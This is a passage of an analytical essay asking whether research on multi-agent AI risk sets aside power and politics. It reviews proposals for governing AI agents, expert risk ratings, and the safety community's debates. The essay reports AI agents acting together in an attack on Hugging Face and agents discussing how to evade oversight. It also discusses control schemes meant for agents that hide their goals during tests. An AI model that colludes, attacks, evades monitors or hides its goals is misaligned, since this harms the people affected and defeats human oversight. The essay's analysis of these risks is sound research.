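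The conclusion follows, but it concerns only what the researcher claimed. Critics also worry about how other people use the model. Someone who bought a house using only the street map could overpay, even if a note on the back explained that the map leaves out prices.

### Models that nobody wrote down

In *Why Model?*, a lecture on simulating societies, Epstein (2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model. The model is usually implicit, and nobody has checked its hidden assumptions for consistency or compared them with data. The choice, then, is whether to write the model down. When people ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he likes to ask whether they can validate their own implicit models.

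The critics rely on models too. Anyone who believes that AI companies race because they want power has an implicit model of what the companies want and how they would respond to a rule that bound them all. If the critics stated their assumptions, other people could change one at a time and see which conclusions still followed.

Epstein also lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explanation, deciding what data to collect, revealing trade-offs and disciplining policy debates. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't predict when the next one will come. Before anyone had looked for radio waves, Maxwell's equations implied that they existed. A critic who complains that a two-firm game cannot forecast what real firms will do may therefore be faulting it for failing at something its builder never meant it to do.

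But Epstein does not excuse every omission, and he accepts that policymakers still need judgment. He says that all models idealise and that the question is whether a model is a "fertile idealization". One of his examples is the Kermack–McKendrick model of epidemics, which explains why an outbreak dies out once enough people are immune. The same model can show what goes wrong when a modeller leaves out inequality.

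### An omission that reverses the answer

Suppose each infected person in a town would infect three others if nobody were immune, and 70 per cent of residents have had a vaccine that always works. Each case then leads to 0.9 new cases on average, so an outbreak dies out. This calculation ignores wealth and housing, but its result still holds if vaccinated and unvaccinated people live side by side.

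Now suppose the town has a rich half, where 90 per cent of people are vaccinated, and a poor half, where 50 per cent are, and that people mix only within their own half. The average for the town is still 70 per cent. But each case leads to 0.3 new cases in the rich half and 1.5 in the poor half, so the outbreak grows there. A health officer who relied on the average would wrongly call the whole town safe. She could correct the mistake by applying the same mathematics to each half separately.

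The same test works for any model that recommends one policy over another. Let *V*₁ be the model's score for the policy it recommends and *V*₂ its score for the alternative, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the effects that the model leaves out. The recommendation stands as long as

*V*₁ + *h*₁ > *V*₂ + *h*₂

The omission is harmless unless the missing effects favour the alternative over the recommended policy by more than the model's margin, *V*₁ − *V*₂, in which case it reverses the advice.

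Often nobody knows *h*₁ or *h*₂. A modeller can still work out how large the missing effect would have to be to change the recommendation, and a critic can argue that it probably is that large. Pointing out that all models leave things out doesn't help the modeller, because misleading models do too.

### Four jobs for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) offer a more specific defence of incomplete work. They acknowledge the complaint that technical research on fairness often treats the existing social order as fixed, and they reject the idea that technology alone can cure injustice. But they describe four ways computing research can support deeper change, each with its own risks.

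One use of technical work is to diagnose a problem by measuring it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial systems for analysing faces did much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and campaigning led some governments to limit the use of facial recognition. Anthropic's Project Deal similarly measured an advantage that the people trading had hardly noticed. But people may start to aim at the measure itself, as some employers do with the 80 per cent rule for hiring tests while overlooking other kinds of discrimination. Measuring a problem also doesn't settle how to solve it, and Americans know a good deal about the extent of homelessness but still disagree about what to do.

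Computing can also serve as a formalizer, because a programmer has to replace a vague aim with an exact one. Suppose a city wants to protect households from financial ruin but can afford to help only one of two. Its help would cut the first household's risk from 90 to 80 per cent, or the second's from 50 to 10 per cent. The city should help the second if it wants as few ruined households as possible, but the first if it wants to reduce the risk of whichever household is worst off. Abebe and colleagues describe an analysis of subsidies in which switching between two equally defensible aims could exactly reverse the order of priority. Stating the aims exactly lets residents see that there is a choice to argue about, though it doesn't settle which aim is better. The danger is that officials will pick whichever aim suits the data they already have.

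Computing serves as a rebuttal when researchers use it to show what computing cannot do. The dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, is an example. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend. A score labels people as high-risk or low-risk, and in both groups 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those labelled low-risk. To match the groups' reoffending rates, the score must label 80 of every 100 people in the first group as high-risk, but only 20 of every 100 in the second. Among people who will not reoffend, 32 out of 50 in the first group (64 per cent) then get the high-risk label, compared with 8 out of 80 in the second (10 per cent). When reoffending rates differ, no score whose labels mean the same in both groups can avoid such gaps unless its predictions are perfect. A city council that objects to these gaps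 therefore has to reconsider how it uses risk scores, since buying a better one will not help.

Hammond and colleagues offer a rebuttal from within multi-agent research, arguing that faithful agents can still come into conflict. If that is right, developers cannot make AI safe just by aligning each system separately, and somebody also has to deal with the relations between the people who use the systems.

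But a rebuttal can backfire by encouraging developers to improve the tool. Abebe and colleagues cite Kevin Haggerty's observation that opponents of surveillance cameras had mostly argued that the cameras did not work, which left them with few arguments against cameras that worked.

The last role is synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about software that American authorities use to run welfare services, but her main concern is poverty. Abebe and colleagues think the book got more attention because it was about technology. The RealPage lawsuits may have drawn attention to high rents in a similar way. The risk is that the public blames the software and forgets about the poverty or the rents.

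These examples matter for the agenda claim because they suggest that an incomplete technical project can either lead to wider reform or take its place. The mathematics alone is not enough to tell which will happen. In Los Angeles, a system ranked homeless people for a limited supply of housing. Such a ranking can help make better use of the beds and also draw attention to how few there are. The mayor's 2016 strategy on homelessness benefited from the system, and more money for low-income housing followed, though this does not prove that the ranking was the cause. On the other hand, Abebe and colleagues warn that a university could equalise its admission offers across groups as a less ambitious substitute for better schools in poor neighbourhoods.

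### How Hammond and colleagues describe their limits

Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their account is complete. They concede that their technical perspective is limited, explain that they chose it because of their expertise and to keep the work manageable, and add that it is not the only approach. Before they turn to safety, governance and ethics, they write that dealing with multi-agent risks will ultimately require "a holistic, sociotechnical approach, building on this perspective".

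The last phrase suggests that engineers and game theorists build the foundations first and social scientists add to them later. A sociologist might want to be involved earlier, in deciding which agents to include and what each can do. Hammond and colleagues mention complex systems, evolution, moral responsibility, legal liability, financial regulation and security in their concluding call for collaboration. They do not mention research on power or distribution, although elsewhere they ask social scientists to help with security.

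They also explain in a footnote that they do not necessarily favour building advanced agents, but expect that somebody will. They suggest that it may be better not to deploy agents where people's aims clash badly.

### Leaving power out on purpose

Some AI safety researchers left power out deliberately. Andrew Critch, who wrote the "production web" story about automated companies, argued in another 2021 post that the effective altruism and rationality communities had paid too little attention to how AI systems serving different people would interact, and to power in general. Much early thinking about AI safety took place in those communities.

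By Critch's account, this began as a policy. Influential people avoided the subject for a time because they feared that companies and governments would start to worry about whose values powerful AI would serve, and would fight over it. Critch sometimes avoided it too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly warned that talk of a race could start one. By 2021 Critch thought silence no longer served any purpose, because companies and governments were already competing.

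He also described how, as a graduate student, he would tell people that AI might wipe out humanity, and some would ask who would get to decide how safe it should be. The conversation then drifted away from extinction, so he got into the habit of resisting such questions. Later, when he had concluded that relations among many parties were themselves part of the danger, his colleagues resisted in the same way.

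Critch compared multi-agent research with the older picture of one AI system and one user, in which people could not disagree with one another. Multi-agent research was the more political of the two. Sociologists compare it with their own work and find that much is missing.

Paul Christiano defended the usual priorities in a comment on the post. According to METR's short profile *Paul Christiano*, he runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He thought Critch had confused studying how conflict stops people from getting things they all want with working out how to shift the balance of power, and in whose favour. In his view, people working on alignment did a lot of the first and little of the second. He explicitly gave priority to "win-wins", and especially to making it less likely that AI would lead to an outcome nobody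 wanted.

Christiano chose to work on reaching the Pareto frontier and to leave the choice of a point on it to others. He was sympathetic to both but thought more work on shared gains would do more good. He also wanted to keep alignment a separate project, because in his experience there was heavy pressure to turn discussions of it into discussions of who should hold power. Critch replied that their community was better at thinking about power than the average AI researcher but worse than the people who were shifting it, and that those people would shape the future.

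Whether it is reasonable to set power aside depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose two AI companies that would otherwise race could merge. The merger would remove the risk of disaster but leave one company in control, while the race, if it ended safely, would leave several companies. Suppose also that a bystander values a safe future with several AI companies at 100, a safe future controlled by one company at 60, and a disaster at 0. If the race carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster, its expected value to the bystander is 50, so the bystander should prefer the merger. If the risk is 20 per cent, the race's expected value is 80, and the bystander should prefer the race.

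The break-even point is a risk of 40 per cent. If a model counted only disasters, the merger would be the better choice in both cases, so leaving out control over the technology doesn't change the advice above 40 per cent but reverses it below. This probably explains some of the hostility between the two camps. People who think disaster is likely see the question of who controls the merged company as a distraction, but it is the main question for people who think disaster is unlikely, so the two camps may not disagree about modelling at all.

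Christiano's choice also relies on a division of labour, which works only if somebody else studies the question of power and can act on it. A merger could settle that question before anyone had studied it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation METR published in August. Safety checks of individual agents had not addressed the possibility that so many would act as a group.

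Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. As far as they knew, security tests of the leading models covered only individual systems, and they called this clearly insufficient. They recommended testing whether groups of agents could get around safeguards that a single agent could not. Another warning came in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were seen discussing how to improve themselves and evade oversight, though nobody could verify what they reported about their own behaviour.

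After the attack, a critic within the safety community argued that OpenAI had neglected a known danger, and that many commentators then repeated the mistake by treating the attack mainly as a sign of what one dangerous model might do. The critic blamed the field's old habit of imagining a single superintelligent system, and wanted tests and monitoring designed for groups of AI systems.

The incident is good evidence that an incomplete analysis can be useful. Researchers who had mostly set politics aside drew attention to a real danger that the usual tests missed, and a study of who owns computing power probably would not have done so. But the incident doesn't prove that their whole approach works, because Hammond and colleagues list so many dangers that some incident was likely to match one of them, and nobody has shown that the tests they recommended would have prevented this one.

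It is also doubtful that the attack was a structural harm. Changing any one of the 700 agents would have made little difference, but a single company ran them all and could have controlled them more tightly. Hugging Face had no say in the test, and the multi-agent analysis leaves open the political questions of whether outsiders should be able to veto such experiments and who should pay when one goes wrong.

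If safety researchers were still neglecting multi-agent risks in 2026, it is also harder to blame the multi-agent framing for drawing attention away from politics. The framing can't have taken up most of the field's attention, though it could still have shaped how people thought about structural risk.

### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

Stating a model's limits is a good answer to the charge of overclaiming. But that charge is only part of the critique, which combines claims about omission, distortion, the agenda and closure.

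Admitting that a model leaves something out does not fix the omission. If the health officer had added that her calculation ignored differences between neighbourhoods, she would have been more honest, but the outbreak in the poor half would still have grown. She needed to do the second calculation, or at least say that uneven vaccination could overturn her conclusion.

A warning can prevent distortion only if it addresses the particular word that might mislead. Hammond and colleagues warn that they use "conflict" in a relatively broad sense, but they don't mention that their definition leaves out disputes over who gets what share. A landlord could read that a market of AI agents had produced no conflict and conclude that the tenants had no grievance.

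The agenda claim is the hardest to answer with a disclaimer. If a funder supported twenty projects on incentives among AI agents and none on who owns the agents, there would be no research on ownership even if every team stated its limits perfectly. The footnote about expecting advanced agents to be built has the same weakness. It answers the charge that Hammond and colleagues promote agents, but most of their recommendations still concern how to make a world full of agents safer. Their remark about not deploying agents is a better answer to the agenda claim because it raises another option.

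Disclaimers can do more to prevent closure, because if an official announced that a model had settled the matter, an opponent could quote the modeller's own statement that it had not. This works only if the disclaimer is still attached when the model reaches the official. Finding out whether it is would require looking at later research and policy.

Modellers could make their disclaimers more useful by naming the omitted fact that would change the advice. A city council told only that a vaccination model "has limitations" doesn't know what to check. If the disclaimer said that the town is protected only if unvaccinated people are spread evenly across it, the council would know to check vaccination rates in the poor half of town.

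## Has the multi-agent framing narrowed research and policy in practice?

Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks in early 2025, and other writers have since used its ideas in surveys, government advice and proposals for controlling AI agents. We can use these later works to test the agenda claim, that the multi-agent framing steers people towards technical remedies, and the closure claim, that it makes political questions look settled. We can also check whether they repeat warnings about a model's limits, since those warnings help only if later readers see them.

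### What later writers did with the terms

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool here is a function an agent can call, for example to read a file, send an email or transfer money. Over that period, tools that let agents change something, instead of only reading or analysing data, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use, estimated from downloads.

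Stein divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the same four areas that Shah and colleagues use at Google DeepMind. But Stein's structural risks come from large numbers of agents taking over work from people. Agents with similar training might all withdraw money at once and start a bank run, or flood emergency phone lines meant for humans. Stein calls these risks "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised.

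Calling structural risk "mostly theoretical" was fair for the agents in the study, since software development accounted for two thirds of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. It would be wrong for structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it in 2019. The market pressure behind Uber's disabled brake was real, and pricing software seems to have raised petrol margins in Germany years before anyone published these tools. Stein limits the claim to AI agents, but a reader who remembered only "structural" and "mostly theoretical" would apply it too broadly.

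A more definite loss occurs in a survey of safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing how AI agents behave. One of its ten categories is multi-agent risk, and it credits Hammond and colleagues with identifying seven risk factors for it. It then lists the forms that the risk takes: agents collude, pass on one another's errors, leak information, produce harmful behaviour that nobody designed, or fail to coordinate.

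The list omits conflict, one of Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes, as well as coercion and extortion, their main examples of unequal power between agents. Someone who built a benchmark from it would have no reason to test whether strong agents threaten weak ones. Li and colleagues also compared twelve models on four existing benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. None of the four was chosen to cover multi-agent risk.

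Government advice can be narrow in scope and still include caveats. In August 2026, Australia's industry department received *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report advises organisations whose agents deal with other agents. It recommends different controls depending on whether one organisation runs the whole system, several share it under agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

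They state that they consider only agents built on language models, do not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, and make no policy recommendations. They also explain that words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply that an agent understands or intends anything.

One politically important exclusion is that Reid and colleagues don't examine cases where the people or firms behind the agents break the rules they agreed to. Their analysis would leave out a company that joined a shared market and then ignored its rules, even if it did so because it was too powerful for anyone to punish. But they state the exclusion openly, so an official who reads their work knows to look elsewhere for that problem.

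### A market with safety rules built in

The agenda claim is about remedies, so proposals for governing agents test it better than definitions do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a designed market. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also co-wrote the Hammond report. "Distributional" refers to abilities spread across many agents, not to who gets what. The authors are concerned that many limited agents could together reach general intelligence, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

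One proposal would keep AI agents in a controlled market, connected to the open internet and the real financial system only through monitored channels. Each agent would have to meet minimum safety standards before entering, and people and software would watch for dangerous patterns. The proposal relies heavily on incentives to keep the agents' behavior safe.

Certification is meant to stop careless agents from undercutting careful ones. Suppose safety checks force a careful agent to charge $12 for a job that a careless one does for $10. Customers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one, and the careful agent will go out of business. A certificate lets customers tell which agent is careful, so that agent can survive if enough customers will pay the extra $2.

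Reputation works through a permanent identity tied to the agent's legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent might also have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to whoever was harmed or to an insurance pool.

Under a system of small taxes, agents would pay for the trouble they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so the fee for adding an entry would rise with its similarity to existing entries. A tiny tax on each exchange between agents would discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per message, for example, an agent that sent 50 messages would pay 5 cents and one that sent ten million would pay $10,000. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such a tax has risks and drawbacks.

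These incentives also affect who can compete. Suppose a bond of $10,000 covers all of an agent's work for a year, and borrowing the money costs 5 per cent, or $500. That adds 5 cents to each job for a company whose agent does 10,000 jobs, but $10 for a sole trader whose agent does 50. The bond may make both agents safer and still drive out the sole trader. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem in disclosure rules, which they would make lighter for small developers, but they don't discuss it for bonds.

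They want to prevent any agent, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of power and computing resources in the market, and they list a tax on excessive accumulation as one measure. They also cite *Agentic Inequality* when they warn that unequal access to agents could widen existing inequalities. This counts against the agenda claim, because critics would expect a framing built on incentives to leave out the ownership of computing power. Still, their first reason for limiting concentration is that a powerful group of agents could resist safety measures, and the limit applies inside the market, so it would not by itself stop one company from owning the market.

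### Rules with penalties attached

A month later, the Italian researchers Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) took up the DeepMind proposal in *Institutional AI* and relied more on enforced rules. They argue that capable agents may develop goals their developers never intended and hide them during tests. They therefore want penalties that make good behaviour an agent's best choice whatever its goals.

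Each rule names who it applies to, what they must or must not do, when it applies, and the penalty for breaking it. For example, "a company testing a self-driving car on public roads must keep emergency braking enabled, or lose its permit for a month". An instruction in an AI system's prompt usually doesn't include a penalty. A public document called the manifest would contain the rules. A program called the oracle would compare the manifest with records of what agents did, and another, the controller, would impose the penalties. An agent that kept breaking rules might go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could regain its standing through good conduct. The researchers call this map of standings and the routes between them a governance graph.

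The penalty has to be larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking the rule. In the brake game, if both firms keep their brakes on, either can gain 1 by switching off, getting 4 instead of 3, but a penalty of 1.5 cuts that 4 to 2.5. If its rival's brake is off, switching off is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, compared with 0 for leaving the brake on. Each firm therefore does better with its brake on whatever the other does. This assumes that the oracle catches every violation. If it catches only half, the expected penalty is 0.75, and switching off is again the better choice unless the penalty is above 2.

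Someone also has to choose which outcome the penalties should support. Pierucci and colleagues define the social optimum as the outcome with the highest total payoff for the players. That definition works in the brake game if only the firms matter. But the two petrol stations in the earlier example earned more at the high price, so comparing their total earnings would favour the cartel. In a companion study of price-setting agents, the same researchers count collusion as a harm to consumers, so they also consider people who don't set prices. Even when the right people are counted, finding the highest total payoff doesn't determine how it should be divided among them.

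The method itself leaves room for political choices, and whoever writes the manifest makes them. A manifest could ban road tests, or forbid landlords' agents from raising a sitting tenant's rent by more than 3 per cent. The same oracle and controller could enforce either rule as long as they could observe violations.

### Who writes the rules, and who can object?

The two proposals answer this differently, and neither answers it fully.

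| | Tomašev and colleagues | Pierucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims | Not specified; licensed private firms may certify that agents meet public safety goals | An "institutional modeller" |
| Who can see the rules | Agents in the market cannot see what triggers an intervention | Everyone can read the manifest |
| Who judges violations | AI judges and overseers, alongside trained human overseers | The oracle, with human regulators watching the results |
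| What follows a mistaken penalty | Work resumes if an investigation finds that stopping it was unwarranted | Permanent logs allow audits and dispute resolution |

Tomašev and colleagues have a good reason for keeping limits secret. If agents knew that 1,000 messages an hour would trigger an investigation, they could send 999. But the owner of a frozen agent would have trouble showing that a secret limit was unfair or wrongly applied. A public manifest allows such objections but also makes the rules easier to evade, which is why Pierucci and colleagues recommend searching their graphs for loopholes.

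People may be able to read a rule without having a say in it. Pierucci and colleagues want agents to behave "according to the preferences of the human modellers". They would check that a graph covers the relevant behaviour, responds reliably, and has large enough penalties. A rule that landlords had written against tenants could pass all three checks. The group takes its grammar of rules from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. In the commons that Ostrom found had lasted for generations, most of the people affected by the rules could usually take part in changing them, but the group's design principles don't include this.

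The method is appealing partly because it scales. Checking every pair among 100 agents for bad interactions would take 4,950 checks, while the rules need checking only once, however many agents join. The system then only has to track each agent's standing. But a biased rule also applies to every agent at once, so control over the manifest becomes more valuable as the system grows.

The proposals differ most on capture, in which the people or firms that rules should restrain gain control of those rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central machinery their market needs for enforcement and disable it or use it as a weapon. They conclude that the governors must remain "accountable and incorruptible" but describe no elections, courts or public ownership that might keep them so.

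In describing its governance graph, *Institutional AI* considers agents that cheat but not people who take control of the rules. Its conclusion invokes Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who defended a strong sovereign, and warns that without such institutions "power becomes unaccountable", meaning the power of deceptive agents. Readers of Hobbes have long asked who restrains the sovereign, and a tenant could ask the same about whoever edits the manifest.

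Members of the same group have also borrowed an idea from the critics' side. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, adapt their title from Michel Foucault's "microphysics of power", the idea that many small, local relations sustain a large-scale order. They apply it to settings where one agent's output becomes another's input, and they want to vary who can address whom, who sees which messages and what each agent remembers. In one experiment, they placed AI agents in a simulated news feed to test whether visible "likes" or an item's position led the agents to follow one another.

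These variables can involve power, for instance if a platform decides which offers a tenant's agent sees. *Agentic Microphysics* lists the distribution of privileges among the things a designer can choose. But Foucault studied how such arrangements govern people, whereas the purpose of the new work is to find arrangements that prevent collusion, herding and chains of errors. The aid agencies Venugopal describes similarly studied politics in order to manage it.

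### How experts rate concentrated power

If the multi-agent framing had led specialists in AI risk to overlook power and inequality, one might expect them to rate related risks low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, provides some evidence. In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. This panel had 272 experts, who took part between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

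On average, the experts gave concentrated power an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the chance fell to 11 per cent, the same as for inequality and unemployment. Even with these countermeasures, all 24 risks were rated at 5 per cent or more, but only five were above 10 per cent. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their rating must lie between 5 and 10 per cent.

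Each expert also chose up to three risks from the full list as their greatest concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), followed by concentrated power (23.5 per cent). Multi-agent risks were not among the top five. This question is a useful check because every expert answered it, including those who knew little about the risks they chose.

The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from the AI race at 17 per cent as things stood, about the same as for concentrated power, but at only 7 per cent with countermeasures. They apparently thought that practical measures would do more to slow a race than to spread power. The difference is uncertain because the groups who rated the two risks only partly overlapped and may have imagined different measures.

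The study's categories separate politics from multi-agent risk. It puts multi-agent risks under "AI system safety, failures & limitations" and classes concentrated power, inequality and the AI race as socioeconomic risks. A critic could complain that this makes interactions among agents look like an engineering problem. But because the study rates the two separately, readers can't mistake work on agents for work on inequality.

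*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses "structural" more broadly than Stein does. It says that concentrated power and other severe risks persist partly because owning a lot of computing power brings cost advantages and because commercial and political power reinforce each other. It calls these dynamics structural and assigns them to competition policy, labour protection and other forms of governance, because a company's safety team could not fix them.

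The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert reasonably objected to giving responsibility to people who lack the power to act on it. But the questionnaire defined responsibility by duty, ability and causal influence, and included no question about who should decide which risks are worth taking or how much say the public should have.

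These ratings count against the idea that experts have forgotten about power, but they are weak evidence of what experts work on. In the same study, 109 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 80 for concentrated power and 66 for inequality and unemployment. Participants could claim several areas, and the organisers recruited partly through their own networks, so these numbers may reflect whom the organisers knew. The numbers are at least compatible with experts worrying about power more than they study it.

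### Who pays, and who does the work?

The claim that the multi-agent framing has narrowed the research agenda is partly about money, and the evidence for that part is thin. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the wider AI safety field grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of threats to human survival. Online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions helped build a community with shared ideas about which problems mattered, and large sums of money supported it.

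That history predates the Hammond report. A community organised around human survival could have neglected inequality even if no one had described AI risk as a game between agents. Andrew Critch described his colleagues as reluctant to discuss power, but he thought they had resisted multi-agent questions too, so their reluctance may not have come from the multi-agent framing.

The newer work comes from a mix of institutions. Stein is affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and the Australian government funded the report on controls. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis. Only nine of the experts who named an employer worked for leading AI companies.

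We cannot predict what a paper will recommend from who funded it. Google DeepMind employees suggested taxing excessive concentrations of computing power, and a bank financed a study that rated concentrated power among the gravest risks. Funding could still affect which questions researchers ask. To find out, someone would have to compare grant applications, including rejected ones, from before and after 2025.

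### Narrowing or ordinary specialisation?

The framing has more clearly narrowed research when a later writer takes over an earlier idea and drops a political part of it without telling readers. A paper about AI agents that doesn't discuss land ownership or housing is weaker evidence, because those subjects may just be outside its scope. By this standard, the missing conflict category in the benchmark survey is fairly good evidence. The Australian report is weaker evidence, because it is a specialised work that explains its limits. Stein's account of structural risk falls in between, because it is openly about agents but gives an older, broader term a narrower meaning.

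The proposed remedies have also changed, though they haven't clearly become less political. Hammond and colleagues discussed legal liability, restrictions on deployment and subsidised access to agents. Tomašev and colleagues keep liability and turn restrictions on deployment into conditions for entering the market. They don't propose subsidies, but they add the limits on concentration and the tax.

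Even if research has neglected some topics, that would not show that the multi-agent framing caused the neglect. The benchmark survey might have left out extortion because few tests for it exist, or because computer scientists rarely study it. Without the Hammond report, the survey might have had no multi-agent category, since safety tests had mostly examined one system at a time. Compared with that older work, the framing broadened the range of risks the field considered.

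A handful of papers also can't show how common narrowing is. These use the vocabulary of multi-agent or structural risk, so they aren't evidence about researchers who rejected it or had never heard of it. *Institutional AI* and *Agentic Microphysics* should not count as two independent signs of a trend because they share several authors. The Delphi panel finished its ratings before Tomašev and colleagues published their proposal in December 2025, so those ratings can't show what effect the proposal had.

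There is even less evidence for closure. Stein's method was part of a trial with British financial authorities, who wanted to track tools that let agents make payments. A regulator could use figures from this method to notice a danger early and still leave Parliament to debate whether agents should handle people's money. In Australia, Reid and colleagues identify problems that no existing organisation is in a position to solve, and leave governments to decide whether to step in. The report carries a notice that it does not commit the government to any course of action.
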